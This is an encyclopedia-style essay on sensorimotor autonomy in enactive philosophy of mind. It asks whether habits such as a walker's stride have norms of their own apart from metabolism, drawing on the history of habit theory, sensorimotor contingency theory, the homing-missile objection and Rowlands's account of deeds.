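# Sensorimotor Autonomy: Whether Habits Have Norms of Their Own, Apart from Metabolism

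## What it means for a habit to have norms of its own

Sensorimotor autonomy is the idea, in the philosophy of mind, that habits can set standards of success and failure that are distinct from the standards of staying alive. Its defenders belong to the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that explains minds through the activity of living, moving bodies and gives little or no role to internal representations. They hold that habits such as walking or reaching can form networks that sustain themselves through use, and that these networks set the standards. Some critics trace every natural standard back to the organism's survival, others think standards need a community to uphold them, and others deny that there are any standards in nature.

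A man who has walked to work in soft shoes for years puts on a pair with thick, stiff soles one morning. His toe catches on the pavement, his heel lands early, and he slows down to watch his feet. By the end of the week the trouble has gone. Something seems to have gone wrong on that first morning, yet his heart and lungs worked as usual, he was in no danger, and he reached the office on time. The new shoes may even be better for his knees. If the faltering stride was a failure, it failed to meet some standard, but it is not obvious whose. The standard could belong to an onlooker who finds the gait clumsy, or it could be the man's own aim of getting to work, although he achieved that. Enactivists suggest that the stride, as an established habit, had its own conditions for continuing, and that the stiff soles disturbed them.

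### Laws and norms

A norm is a standard by which a state or act of a system counts as better or worse, as success or failure. Unlike a law of nature, which describes what happens, a norm can be violated. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, note that it makes sense to say a bacterium failed to move up a sugar gradient, but hardly that a planet failed to follow its orbit. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, adds that a planet does nothing wrong if its orbit is unstable, and neither does a snow crystal when it melts. A heart, however, can pump badly while it goes on pumping. Barandiaran uses this difference as a test of whether the word "function" adds anything to a plain description of a process, and holds that it doesn't where nothing could count as malfunctioning.

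A thing with no norms of its own can still be judged by someone else's. If a space agency uses a planet's orbit to steer a probe towards a comet, the orbit serves the mission well or badly, but the mission is the agency's. Similarly, whether a coffee machine or a car is broken depends on what somebody wants from it, and Barandiaran and Egbert note that a single object can be broken for one purpose and fine for another. An intrinsic norm comes from the organisation of the system itself, not from a designer or observer. The debate is about whether the walker's stride has a norm like that, or only the norms that he and the onlookers apply to it.

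Two familiar accounts of natural function take their standard from outside the present system. On the evolutionary account, developed mainly by the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a trait works properly when it does what natural selection favoured it for doing. Christopher Boorse's biostatistical account compares a trait with its typical performance in organisms of the same species, age and sex. Barandiaran objects that both accounts must class a new trait as non-functional or dysfunctional, even if it benefits its bearer, because it is rare and has no history of selection. The objection has some force for habits, since a person's particular gait is not a product of evolution, even if the legs may be. Enactive theorists therefore look for the standard in what keeps a system going now.

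### Autonomy, with the cell as the standard case

"Autonomy" has a technical meaning here, which Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) explain in *The Enactive Approach* through a procedure. An investigator disturbs one process at a time and watches the others. Turning a thermostat up or down changes a room's temperature, but unplugging the air conditioner stops temperature regulation altogether. When disturbing one process stops another in this way, the first enables the second, and the investigator draws an arrow from the first to the second. If every process in a network receives an arrow from another member and sends one to another member, the network is operationally closed, meaning that each process depends on, and helps to enable, other processes in the network. An operationally closed network can still depend on things outside it. Plants cannot photosynthesise without the sun, but the sun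 shines whether or not there are plants, so it remains outside the network.

Closure alone is easy to achieve. In a cellular automaton, a computer model made of cells that update their states by rule, the cells can hold one another in equilibrium and so form a closed loop of dependence. Di Paolo and Thompson also require precariousness, which means that the processes would run down or stop if the network did not keep sustaining them. A process that could continue with outside support alone is not precarious, even if the network also supports it. An autonomous system has both closure and precariousness. Its processes depend on and sustain one another, so that together they form a distinct unit.

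In a living cell, the membrane and the metabolism depend on each other. The membrane keeps the metabolism's catalysts from drifting apart, without which the reactions would slow or stop, and the metabolism supplies the components that repair the membrane, without which it would decay. The cell also has viability conditions, limits beyond which its self-sustaining organisation is lost. Barandiaran and Egbert imagine a cell in which, above 57°C, reactions run so fast that waste cannot leave in time and the cell bursts. This limit depends on the cell's own chemistry. Staying below 57°C is then a metabolic norm for this cell, meaning a norm set by what keeps a living body's material self-production going.

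Precariousness is harder to define than this suggests. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish three kinds of fragility (systemic, processual and thermodynamic) using a glider, a small pattern that moves across the grid of the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. The kinds differ in which features of a system the modeller writes into its definition and which emerge and need constant upkeep. The distinction also applies to habits. If we take the walker's legs, nerves and pavements as given, we will find much less that could break down than if we also ask what maintains them.

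### From "it would cease" to "it is bad for it"

The cell bursts above 57°C, which is an undisputed chemical fact. Enactive theorists want to conclude that heat is also bad for the cell. They argue that, unlike a stone, which lasts as long as nothing disturbs it, a cell lasts only because its processes keep doing certain things. Which things these are depends on how the cell works, not on anyone's interest in it. Because of the cell's organisation, some events help to keep it in existence and others help to end it, and on this view that difference already is a distinction between good and bad for the cell. Hans Jonas, the philosopher of biology whose work underlies much of this thinking, wrote that for metabolism "to be" is the intrinsic goal.

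The obvious objection, from David Hume, is that statements about how a thing operates don't seem to entail any statement about how it ought to operate. Barandiaran and Egbert answer with an idea they take from Immanuel Kant, that one should derive norms from what makes a thing possible, not from what it happens to do. In their example, nobody could communicate if everybody lied all the time, so truthfulness is a condition of communication, and "do not lie" is a norm of speech.

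Philosophers dispute this step, and the illustration shows why. Speakers already care about getting through to one another, and that concern turns a condition of communication into something they ought to respect. The cell also has a condition to meet, but philosophers disagree about whether anything plays the role of the concern. Mojica (2021), in *The enactive naturalization of normativity*, describes the norm of self-maintenance as the basis on which enactivists claim continuity between biological, cognitive and social norms, so the dispute bears on that claim too.

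Even someone who grants the step needs more than a limit that must not be crossed. If crossing it means death, no failure is ever reversible, and the walker stumbled and recovered. Barandiaran and Egbert built a very simple model of a cell to deal with this. They write A for the concentration of all the chemicals that make up its metabolism and F for the concentration of food. A then changes at the rate

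d[A]/dt = −k_b[A]³/6 + k_f[F][A]²/2 − k_d[A]

where the middle term is the production of A from food, the first is the same reaction running backwards, and the last is decay. With their reaction constants (0.45, 1 and 1) and food fixed at 1.4, the cell settles either at zero, which is death, or at about 7.57. The tipping point between the two lies near 1.76. When food is below roughly 1.09, no amount of A is enough to save the cell.

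This yields regions instead of a single boundary between life and death. In the viable region, the cell will stay alive if nothing around it changes. In the region called precarious, it is alive but will die unless the food supply improves. (The cell is precarious everywhere in the general sense given earlier, since it always depends on its own upkeep.) In the terminal region, it is still alive, but no possible change can rescue it. For every point in the precarious region, there is a smallest steady increase in food that would return the cell to the viable region before it dies, and the map of these required increases is the "normative field". The field gives norms a degree as well as a direction. It also shows that a norm of this sort is a fact about what would happen under various conditions, not a mechanism inside the cell.

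Barandiaran and Egbert then let the cell swim like the bacterium *E. coli*, straight ahead while food is increasing and off in a random direction when it is decreasing. One simulated cell started in the precarious region, swam the wrong way for a while, turned into the viable region, slipped out of it and got back. They count swimming the wrong way and leaving the viable region as mistakes, although the cell survived. Another cell was swimming the right way near the end but died because it gained food too slowly. So whether a cell follows the norm does not determine whether it survives, as should be the case if the norm is more than another name for survival.

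They acknowledge a gap in the model. The cell swims in response to food regardless of the state of its metabolism, so it follows its norm blindly. *The Challenge of Normativity* (2025) sets a stricter requirement, under which behaviour is normatively guided only if a present discrimination of better from worse steers it. A good result that comes about by accident or through past selection is not enough. Any claim that a habit has norms must meet the same requirement.

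### Three conditions for agency

A norm must apply to something. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), name three conditions a system must meet to be an agent. These conditions have become the common reference point in this literature.

Individuality means the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every individual needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Some individuals must therefore draw their own boundaries, as a cell does by producing its membrane.

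Interactional asymmetry means that the system is an active source of what passes between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues explain this activity as modulation, in which the agent alters the conditions of its interaction with the environment. Let S be the state of the agent, E the state of the environment, and p the conditions under which they interact. S and E each change in a way that depends on both, which is symmetrical. The asymmetry arises because at certain times the agent changes some of the conditions, so that Δp = H(S). A person diving off a cliff does this when their muscles exchange solid ground for free fall. Energy use alone can't be the criterion, since the wind supplies most of the energy when a bird glides. Statistical measures of influence also fail, because the diver and someone who falls off the cliff differ physically for only a split second.

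Normativity means that the system regulates the interaction according to a norm of its own, and can fail to do so. The worked cases show that a system can meet some of the conditions without meeting the others.

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Norm from the system itself? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
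| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food as its metabolism requires | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A tremor comes from the person's own body and uses the body's own energy, but it is not an action, because it is not subject to any norm. A defender of sensorimotor norms has to show that a habitual stride, unlike a tremor, is subject to a norm, and that this norm does not come entirely from the walker's health or his plans for the day.

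Barandiaran and colleagues use the three conditions to define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its interactions with its environment according to norms that its own viability conditions establish. Cells satisfy this definition, but it does not mention chemistry. The interdependent processes could be reactions or organs, and they also list large-scale patterns of brain activity, sensorimotor loops (circuits in which movement changes sensation and sensation guides movement) and social habits. The definition might therefore apply to habits, though they leave open whether autonomy without metabolism exists.

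### The proposal and its rivals

On this proposal, a habit is a pattern of sensorimotor coordination that, when enacted, maintains the mechanisms that produce it. Habits can also form networks in which they sustain one another. The conditions that keep a habit or network going set a sensorimotor norm, which is distinct from the body's metabolic norms.

For the walker, this would mean that years of walking had maintained the coordination of muscle, balance and footfall that made the next day's walk possible. The stiff soles would have upset that coordination by changing how the ground felt at each step. Barandiaran and Rama give a recent version in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, where purposive behaviour consists in managing tensions among goals that depend on one another.

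Those who accept the proposal are pluralists about autonomy, meaning that they recognise several kinds, each with its own norms. Monists recognise one basic kind, the material autonomy of the living body, and derive all other norms from it. On their view, a stride can go wrong only in a sense that depends, perhaps indirectly, on the organism's survival. A more radical group denies that self-maintenance yields norms at all, for cells or for habits. *Living systems*, which compares the enactive approach with the older theory of the biologist Humberto Maturana, raises the underlying question of whether words like "purpose" and "value" are any more appropriate for organisms than for the rest of nature.

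The disagreement also bears on machines that do not metabolise. If all norms are metabolic, things can go well or badly for a robot only by somebody else's standard. But Tomczyk observes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three conditions for agency do not explicitly include being alive. Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017) argue in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems* that even a physically built Turing machine, the simplest kind of general computer, can meet the classical enactive criteria for autonomy, while Di Paolo and Thompson doubt that computation can fully capture precariousness.

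## Two traditions in the philosophy of habit

Whether a habit can have norms of its own depends partly on what a habit is. Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2014), in *A genealogical map of the concept of habit*, trace the views of 77 thinkers, from Aristotle to the late 1980s, and sort them into seven schools and two broad trends, associationist and organicist. Associationists see a habit as a link that repetition forms between simple elements, such as two ideas or a stimulus and a response. Organicists see it as a stable pattern of activity that involves the whole organism and its surroundings and grows stronger by being carried out. The enactive proposal descends from organicism, while neuroscientists who study habit mostly work with associationist ideas.

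### Habit as a link

John Locke used the association of ideas to explain a mental fault. He thought the mind sometimes joins ideas that have nothing in common, because they happened to occur together or because a strong passion linked them (Dromelet, 2025, *Triadic Law of Habit*). David Hume instead treated association as the ordinary way one idea leads to another. Someone who has often felt heat near a flame expects heat on seeing the next flame, without stopping to reason. In general, the more often one idea has followed another, the more likely it is to do so again.

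David Hartley, a physician, proposed a bodily mechanism for association in 1749. He held that sensations change the way the nerves vibrate, and that repetition leaves miniature copies of these vibrations in the brain. In his account, the vibrations of two sensations combine if the sensations often occur together, and if one regularly follows the other, the first comes to trigger the second. Scientists have abandoned the theory of vibrations, but James Mill and Alexander Bain kept Hartley's principles. Bain also emphasized bodily movement, and *Habit and Automatism* (Sandreschi de Robertis, 2025) describes how this made association a matter of physiology.

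Conwy Lloyd Morgan and Edward Thorndike then studied habits in animals. The National Academy of Sciences memoir of Thorndike (2024) describes kittens that tried many other things before they touched the bolt that would let them out. Over repeated trials, the useless movements faded and the kittens made the right one sooner. Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, explained such learning with two laws. Under the Law of Effect, satisfaction after a response strengthens its connection with the situation, and discomfort weakens it. Under the Law of Exercise, the connection strengthens, other things being equal, in proportion to how often the animal has made that response in that situation, and to the connection's average vigour and duration.

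The Law of Exercise comes close to the enactive idea of a habit that maintains itself, since each performance makes the next more likely. Thorndike later lost faith in it. *After the Puzzle Boxes* (Hearst, 1999) describes the best-known of his tests, from around 1930, in which blindfolded people tried to draw hundreds of four-inch lines without finding out how long each line was. If repetition alone strengthened a response, the lengths they drew most often at the start should have become more common. They didn't, although people improved when they were told the actual length after each attempt. Thorndike admitted "I was wrong", and concluded that repetition matters mainly because it gives the Law of Effect more chances to operate.

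The result counts against the idea that bare repetition keeps a habit going, but the test was harsh, because a blindfolded person drawing lines gets little feedback from the movement, whereas a walker sees and feels the result of each step. Repetition has also found some renewed support in neuroscience. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* reports on mice that had to match actions to sounds. A dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, reinforced pairings that the mice repeated, regardless of the pairings' value. The signal could not produce reward-guided learning alone, but combined with the better-known reward signal, it made the pairings more stable. So repetition may help preserve a habit that reward first selected.

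Behaviourists reduced the theory to what they could observe from outside. John B. Watson wanted psychology to predict and control behaviour, and his successors left out whatever happened between stimulus and response. A habit became, in effect, the probability of a response given a stimulus, P(R | S). B. F. Skinner dropped the word "habit" and spoke of the rate of a conditioned response.

This lets experimenters count responses and work out how they depend on reward, timing and practice. Thorndike, for example, expected that a cat would quickly learn to turn a button if doing so opened its box one second later, but would almost certainly never learn if the delay was five hundred seconds. The theory also helped physiologists decide where to look for the basis of habit. As early as 1911, Thorndike placed the strength of a habit in the synapses, the junctions between neurons, though he could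 only guess at what changed there. Associationism strongly influenced the modern idea that neurons strengthen their connections through use.

The theory's precision also made it easier to attack. Edward Tolman's experiments on how rats learn mazes and Noam Chomsky's criticism of Skinner's account of language helped to turn psychologists towards cognitivism, which explains the mind as information processing. "Representation" replaced "habit", and "computation" replaced "association". Barandiaran and Di Paolo plot how often the words "habit" and "representation" occur in English non-fiction. For most of the second half of the twentieth century, "habit" declines while "representation" rises, and the trends reverse around the start of the twenty-first. They call this evidence very coarse. The cognitivists argued against the behaviourists' concept of habit, which was different from the organicists'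 concept.

### Habit as part of a whole

Aristotle distinguished *ethos*, the process of becoming accustomed, from *hexis*, the settled disposition that results and becomes second nature. A *hexis* is by definition a way of being well or badly disposed, so Aristotle's concept of habit includes a standard. But the standard comes from the essence of the creature that has the habit. A vice is bad for a human being however well established it is, and further practice only makes things worse.

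Later organicists looked for the source of order in habits themselves. On their view, as Barandiaran and Di Paolo put it, habits are "both cause and effect of their own enactment". Félix Ravaisson, whose thesis *Of Habit* (1838) is a landmark of this tradition, started from the premise that every being tends to persist in its way of being. In his account, when we first learn a movement, we think of its goal and aim at it from a distance. With practice the distance shrinks until the goal "becomes fused with" the inclination to move, as he writes in a passage quoted in Brincker's *The Backside of Habit*. A habitual act can then have a purpose without the agent having to think of it.

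John Dewey called habits "demands for certain kinds of activity" and thought that together they make up the self. He warned against picturing them as tools that lie in a box until we decide to use them. In an 1896 essay, he had already attacked dividing behaviour into a stimulus, a response and a connection between them, because an organism's current activity helps determine what acts on it as a stimulus.

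Maurice Merleau-Ponty, the French phenomenologist, likewise denied that habit is an automatism or a form of knowledge, and saw it as the body's power to enlarge its world by taking up new instruments. On this view, the walker in stiff shoes would spend the week making them part of how he walks, not just adding a response to a list. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist, began his theory of mental development with habit, and used "equilibration" for the way schemes regain stability after a disturbance.

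### The double law of habit

Repetition appears to dull what we passively feel and strengthen what we actively do. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, wrote in 1736 that people who often see others suffer feel less pity each time, but if they make a practice of helping, they help more readily. Ravaisson later called this principle the "double law of habit."

The fullest version of the double law may be older than Ravaisson's. Piazza (2025), in *Rethinking the Double Law of Habit with Maine de Biran*, finds all its elements in an 1802 essay by the French philosopher Maine de Biran. Biran noticed that each half of the law has a further consequence. A sensation that fades through repetition can leave a need behind, as when a familiar food tastes of less and less but becomes harder to do without. An action that repetition has made easy can start to happen without thought, as if in sleepwalking.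 This worried Biran, who urged people to repeat on purpose what they had been doing by habit. Ravaisson was more hopeful and saw the same spontaneity as a trace of intelligence. Biran also admitted exceptions to the rule that feelings fade with repetition, since superstitions and unsatisfied passions often grow stronger the more we dwell on them.

The double law of habit may not be a single law. In *Rethinking the Double Law of Habit*, Morelli (2025) distinguishes four things that philosophers have meant by the "passive" side of habit: undergoing habituation, feeling less, not being aware of something, and acting with little conscious attention. A man who no longer notices the pavement under his feet may feel it less, or he may only have stopped attending to it.

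Skilled habits raise another difficulty. In their preface to a 2025 issue of the journal JoLMA, Roberta Dreon and Marco Piazza point out that what Dewey called intelligent habits seem to make people more sensitive to their surroundings. A practised artist, for example, moves more fluently than a beginner and also notices more about the material.

### Does the division fit the history?

Barandiaran and Di Paolo say their map shows only the big picture. A line between two thinkers can stand for an intellectual debt, a criticism or a vaguer inspiration. They count Aristotle as a forerunner of organicism, but note that historians also credit him with the central idea of associationism.

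Recent work on the double law blurs the division further. According to Piazza, Hume took the law from Butler and explained it by the flow of "animal spirits", a fluid that many physicians then believed ran through the nerves. Dromelet also finds the law in Hartley, along with a third principle by which feelings move from sensations to more abstract ideas. So two of the main associationists accepted a law now more often linked with Ravaisson.

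The French tradition also included mechanists. Sandreschi de Robertis traces two lines of thought from the double law. One leads from Biran to Léon Dumont and Théodule Ribot, who treated habit as mechanical; Ribot used "habits" and "automatic actions" as synonyms. The other leads from Ravaisson to Merleau-Ponty and Paul Ricoeur, for whom habit is a flexible way of engaging with the world. A reader who knew only the 2014 map might expect all French philosophers of habit to be organicists.

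William James is the hardest to place in either tradition. Barandiaran and Di Paolo list him among the pragmatists whom organicism influenced, but his basic account sounds like associationism. For James, a simple habit is a reflex discharge along a path in the nervous system, and a complex habit is a chain of such discharges. In an act made up of seven muscular contractions, A to G, a beginner has to choose each one, while a practised person only has to start A. The sensation that A produces then sets off B, and so on to G.

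Yet Morelli shows that James described nervous tissue as plastic, meaning that it yields to an influence but not all at once, and thought that sensation continued to guide the chain of movements. A knitter can hold a lively conversation because she still feels in her hands how the knitting is going. She pays these sensations little attention, but they "immediately call our attention if they go wrong". James also departed from the usual form of the double law by attributing ease of movement to more permeable nerve paths, without supposing that sensation had weakened.

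The division therefore classifies claims better than it classifies philosophers. A philosopher can believe that habits depend on paths in the nervous system, as James did, and still deny that they are blind. But the claims do conflict, and the conflict matters for whether habits have norms.

### What depends on the choice

If a habit is a single link between stimulus and response, it is hard to see how the walker's stride could have failed. The stiff soles changed the stimulus, which changed the response. The old connection may be as strong as ever, and even if it weakened, a low value of P(R | S) is no worse for the connection than a high one. If a habit is instead a network in which footfall, balance and pace depend on one another, trouble with one can spread to the rest, and the walker could lose that organisation. As with the cell, this leaves open whether losing it would be bad, and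 for what.

The two traditions also explain the purpose of habits differently. Under the Law of Effect, a habit survives because its results satisfy the animal. Thorndike saw that satisfaction is a poor guide to health, since people acquire a habit of taking morphine. He explained this by proposing that neurons preserve the synapses that favour their own life processes, so a habit can suit the neurons for the moment while it harms the body. A monist about autonomy could welcome this idea, because it treats a conflict between habit and health as a conflict between the needs of some cells and those of the whole animal, and gives the habit no purpose of its own. Ravaisson did give habit its own purpose, but he relied on a metaphysics in which nature and mind are continuous, so enactivists who want a naturalistic account need another basis for it.

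James's remark about sensations that "go wrong" describes an error that shows up within the habitual act, but it may not show that habits have norms of their own. The sensation might count as wrong only because it differs from what usually comes at that point. That would be a standard of typical performance, like the one in Boorse's account of function, and open to the same objection. For a habit to go wrong by a norm of its own, the deviation would have to affect whether the habit can continue.

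Biran and Ricoeur disagreed about whether habits create needs. Biran thought that they do, although he attributed the resulting desires to an instinct of the bodily organs. Ricoeur replied in 1950, in passages that Piazza quotes, that habit never creates a need. He held that it only gives an existing need a customary outlet, and that even a craving for stimulants draws on earlier needs. If Ricoeur is right, a habit can serve those needs well or badly, but it adds no standard of its own.

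## Sensorimotor contingency theory and the charge that it has no norms

The most exact account of how movement and sensation fit together in a habit comes from a theory of perception. O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, argued that seeing is exploring the world with a practical mastery of how sensory input changes with movement. They call the laws governing these changes sensorimotor contingencies. On their view, the brain doesn't need a detailed inner picture, because the world stays available for another look. Noë developed the idea in his 2004 book, *Action in Perception*. *Precis of Action in perception* (Noë, 2006) summarizes the book's claim by comparing all perception to touch, since what we perceive depends on what we do, know how to do or are ready to do.

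In sensorimotor contingency theory, people can have or lack mastery of how their movements change their sensory input. Critics doubt that this distinction supplies the kind of standard a habit needs, because a homing missile also adjusts to how its movements change its input, and it is hard to believe that anything goes well or badly for the missile.

### How a line changes as the eye moves

When someone looks at the middle of a long horizontal line, its image traces a great arc across the back of the eyeball. If they look up to a point above the line, the image moves to a different arc, which would appear curved on a flattened-out retina, and falls where the eye samples colour less densely. But if they move their eyes along the line, the image covers the same receptors and the input does not change, provided the line is long enough for its ends not to matter.

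O'Regan and Noë point out that this would be true even if the retina were corrugated or the optic nerve scrambled its signals. Straightness therefore shows up in how the input changes, whatever code the brain uses. On their view, the brain only needs to be attuned to the rule these changes follow for a person to see the line as straight. It doesn't have to correct the curved image first, as the older view held.

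O'Regan and Noë treat shape in general the same way. A round coin, seen from a distance and tilted by an angle θ, has an image cos θ times as high as it is wide, so at 60° the image is half as high as it is wide. One patient, blind from birth until his cataracts were removed, was surprised that a coin could change its shape so much. People who have always been able to see hardly notice, because they are used to these changes in the image. For O'Regan and Noë, the visual quality of a shape is the set of all the distortions it would undergo if it or the viewer moved.

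This mastery is know-how. Few people could state the rule for the coin, but many notice when such rules change, as when new glasses make things distort with each turn of the head. O'Regan and Noë hold that visual awareness also requires the perceiver to use this mastery in planning, reasoning or speech. A driver deep in conversation, for example, can keep adjusting to the car in front without being aware that it is red.

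### Four kinds of contingency

Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013), in *A dynamical systems account of sensorimotor contingencies*, argue that the theory's central term, "sensorimotor contingency", covers several different things, and they define four. They first describe an agent and its surroundings as a loop. The state of the environment, e, affects the sensors, s, which affect the agent's internal state, a. The internal state drives the motor commands, m, which change the body's position, p, and this changes what the sensors are exposed to.

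We find the *sensorimotor environment* by cutting this loop. We delete the equation by which the internal state drives the motor commands, ṁ = M(a), and let m vary freely. This leaves a relation between movement and input, which in simple cases has the form s = g(m), with local slope ∂s/∂m. The relation is the same for every agent with the same body and surroundings, whatever the agent does. The line and the coin are examples of this kind of relation, as are most examples in the literature.

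The *sensorimotor habitat* again includes the whole loop. It is the set of all paths through sensory and motor states that the agent can produce, given how it responds to what it senses. The local measure is now the total derivative ds/dm, because m is no longer a free variable. Buhrmann and colleagues compare the sensorimotor environment to a room, whose walls limit what a person can do there but don't determine whether they meditate or exercise.

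A *sensorimotor coordination* is a pattern within the habitat that occurs reliably and contributes to a task or goal. A *sensorimotor strategy* is a way of organising coordinations that the agent uses regularly because it is better by some norm, such as speed or low effort. Squeezing a sponge between finger and thumb illustrates all four concepts.

| Kind | In the case of the sponge | Depends on |
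|---|---|---|
| Environment | Pressure rises as the fingers close, and vanishes if they are further apart than the sponge is wide | Body and surroundings |
| Habitat | The person squeezes until the resistance reaches a certain level, eases off, and squeezes again | The above and internal activity |
| Coordination | The distance the fingers travel before they turn back distinguishes soft sponges from hard ones | The above and a task |
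| Strategy | A worker with thousands of sponges to sort settles on one quick squeeze or several more reliable ones | The above and a norm |

Buhrmann and colleagues then applied the definitions to a simulated agent that moves left and right past bell-shaped bumps. Its single sensor measures how close the agent is to whatever is directly in front of it, and its tiny neural network receives only the rate at which that reading changes. The agent has to approach the top of narrow bumps and move away from wide ones. Because the bumps vary in height and position, the agent cannot distinguish narrow bumps from wide ones by a single reading. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly selects and varies the best-scoring networks, produced one that could do the task.

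The agent's sensorimotor environment is simple. The agent's input is proportional to the slope of the bump at its position multiplied by its velocity, so the input stays the same if position and velocity both change sign. Wide bumps have gentler slopes and give weaker input. But this relation would hold for any agent with the same body, and it doesn't explain how this agent tells the bumps apart.

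The habitat explains this. For any fixed input, the network tends towards one of two velocities, about 0.6 in one direction or 0.2 in the other. Neither is zero, so the agent can stay near a peak only by switching between them. At a narrow bump, its first approach carries it far enough to start the switching, and it moves towards the top in lopsided oscillations. At a wide bump, it does not get as far before it settles into one of the velocities and moves away.

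Both the oscillation and the retreat count as coordinations because each reliably contributes to the task. The oscillation is produced by the agent and the bump together, since the network keeps approaching a state that the agent's movement then shifts. The task is too simple to illustrate strategies.

### Where the standard enters

Buhrmann and colleagues mention norms explicitly only when defining strategies, and they decline to discuss where norms come from. They hold that their four definitions work equally well whether a researcher takes norms from cybernetics, Millikan's account of evolved functions or enactive theories of agency.

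But a coordination already needs a standard, because it has to contribute to a task, and that means little unless the agent can fail at the task. Suppose the researchers had wanted an agent that approached wide bumps and avoided narrow ones. The agent they evolved would then have failed, although its equations and movements would have been the same. Nothing in its sensorimotor environment or its habitat makes the oscillation a success. The standard came from the researchers, who decided how to score the networks. Strategies add finer grades of better and worse to that existing standard.

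The walker in stiff shoes fits the scheme well up to the same point. The soles changed his sensorimotor environment, because the same push of the foot now produced different sensations, and this changed his habitat too. By the end of the week he had new coordinations. This describes how his stride changed, but the first morning was a failure only if something had already determined what the stride should achieve.

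### The homing missile

O'Regan and Noë introduced the missile example themselves to explain what they meant by attunement. If the missile turns left, the image of the target aeroplane shifts to the right, and if it slows down, the image shrinks. A working guidance system adjusts to these changes, so they described it as having "mastery" of the contingencies of tracking aeroplanes.

Thompson (2005), in *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*, used the missile example against them. He argued that knowledge requires a knower, and that an observer merely attributes knowledge to the missile. He contrasted the missile with a bacterium that swims towards sugar. The bacterium's sensing and movement also depend on each other, but its movements serve its own self-production, and sugar counts as food only in relation to its metabolism. The missile does not produce or maintain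 itself, so it has no point of view from which anything could matter. Thompson proposed adding autonomy to the theory, though radical enactivists deny that self-maintenance yields norms even for the bacterium.

The missile lacks both a subject and a criterion of doing well. When we say that it fails by missing the aeroplane, we are applying the standard of the people who launched it. Persistence can hardly be its own standard, since the missile destroys itself when it succeeds. O'Regan and Noë almost concede that it has no criterion of its own. They write that mastery makes sense only in relation to a system's behaviour and purpose in its usual setting, and that the same guidance system, installed in a fairground ride, might need to make frightening lunges that would be faults in a weapon.

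Their treatment of a faulty missile shows how much depends on purpose. They write that such a missile no longer has mastery of tracking but still has "a kind of ineffectual mastery" of its contingencies. Buhrmann and colleagues remove the paradox by saying that a working missile exhibits coordinations, while a faulty one may follow perfectly stable paths that are not coordinations because they do not help it track aeroplanes. This is clearer, but it relies on the goal of tracking aeroplanes, which the missile's makers gave it.

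O'Regan and Noë could object that they never said the missile could see, since they require a perceiver to use its mastery of sensorimotor contingencies in thought and planning. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio tested that defence in a commentary published with the article. They described a robot that plays ping-pong, learns its own contingencies, and uses them to pursue simple goals, such as winning, but not by too many points. The robot seemed to them to meet every condition of the theory, but they found it implausible that it had any visual experience. O'Regan and Noë replied that the robot was far too simple, with no background of intentions, concepts or language, and that a robot which engaged with the world thoughtfully and adaptably would have at least primitive visual experience.

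That may be a good answer about experience, but it doesn't help with norms. A more sophisticated robot could pursue more goals, and do so more flexibly, but they would all still be goals that somebody had given it.

### Rowlands's dilemma

Rowlands (2007), in *Understanding the "active" in "enactive"*, raised a related problem about representation. Representations are normative in that they can be right or wrong. An experience of a bottle on the table, for instance, is mistaken if no bottle is there. O'Regan and Noë want exploratory activity to explain much of what older theories explained by internal representations, and Rowlands asks what kind of activity could do this.

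If O'Regan and Noë mean action in the ordinary sense, their theory would explain representation in terms of representation. On the usual accounts, whether someone who pats their head while rubbing their stomach performs one action or two depends on whether they had one intention or two, and intentions represent things. Rowlands finds the same circularity in the idea of mastery. O'Regan and Noë officially treat mastery as know-how, but they often describe it as knowing *that* certain changes would follow certain movements, and knowledge of facts is representational.

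Suppose instead that they mean only bodily movement and its effects. The theory is then no longer circular, but it no longer accounts for the difference between right and wrong. Movements cause changes in input, but the fact that a movement causes a change doesn't determine whether it should. Rowlands argues that no amount of causal contact with the world is enough for representation. Sensorimotor activity therefore seems either to presuppose representation or to lack normativity.

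Rowlands's solution is a class of acts, which he calls "deeds", that have norms without getting them from an intention. A review of his book *Body Language* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a catcher's fingers taking up position to catch a fast ball. The catcher does this without forming an intention about each finger. In *The normativity of action* (2006), Rowlands describes the norms of such acts as *sui generis*, because they do not derive from any separate representation.

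His main example comes from a study in which Michael Land and Peter McLeod filmed the eye movements of three cricketers facing a bowling machine that delivered balls at 25 metres per second. Each batsman watched the ball leave the machine, then his eyes jumped ahead to where he expected it to bounce and stayed there for about 200 milliseconds after the bounce. The professional followed the ball smoothly for more of its flight, so the jump made up only about 48% of his gaze shift before the bounce, compared with 77% for the weakest player. The weakest player also started late, and would have missed the bounce of a fast enough ball. When balls bounced early, the other two were looking at the right spot about 100 milliseconds before the ball arrived.

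Batsmen generally have no idea that they do this, so Rowlands concludes that they cannot intend it. They learned the pattern by trial and error, and they use it now because it worked before. He argues that this history gives the pattern the proper function of tracking the ball. The eyes can then misrepresent the ball's path if it differs from the one their movements are supposed to track. Rowlands adds that the eye movements meet the other usual conditions for representation. They carry information, can occur without the feature they track, and form part of a larger system.

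### Possible sources of a norm

The concept of a deed would fit the walker's stride, since he doesn't intend each placement of his foot either. His stride lasted for years because it carried him along without stumbling, so judged by that learned function, it failed on the first morning, even though he reached the office on time. This gives the concept of a deed an advantage over the bare theory of contingencies. A sensorimotor theorist could also appeal to evolution, at least for basic abilities such as following a moving object with the eyes.

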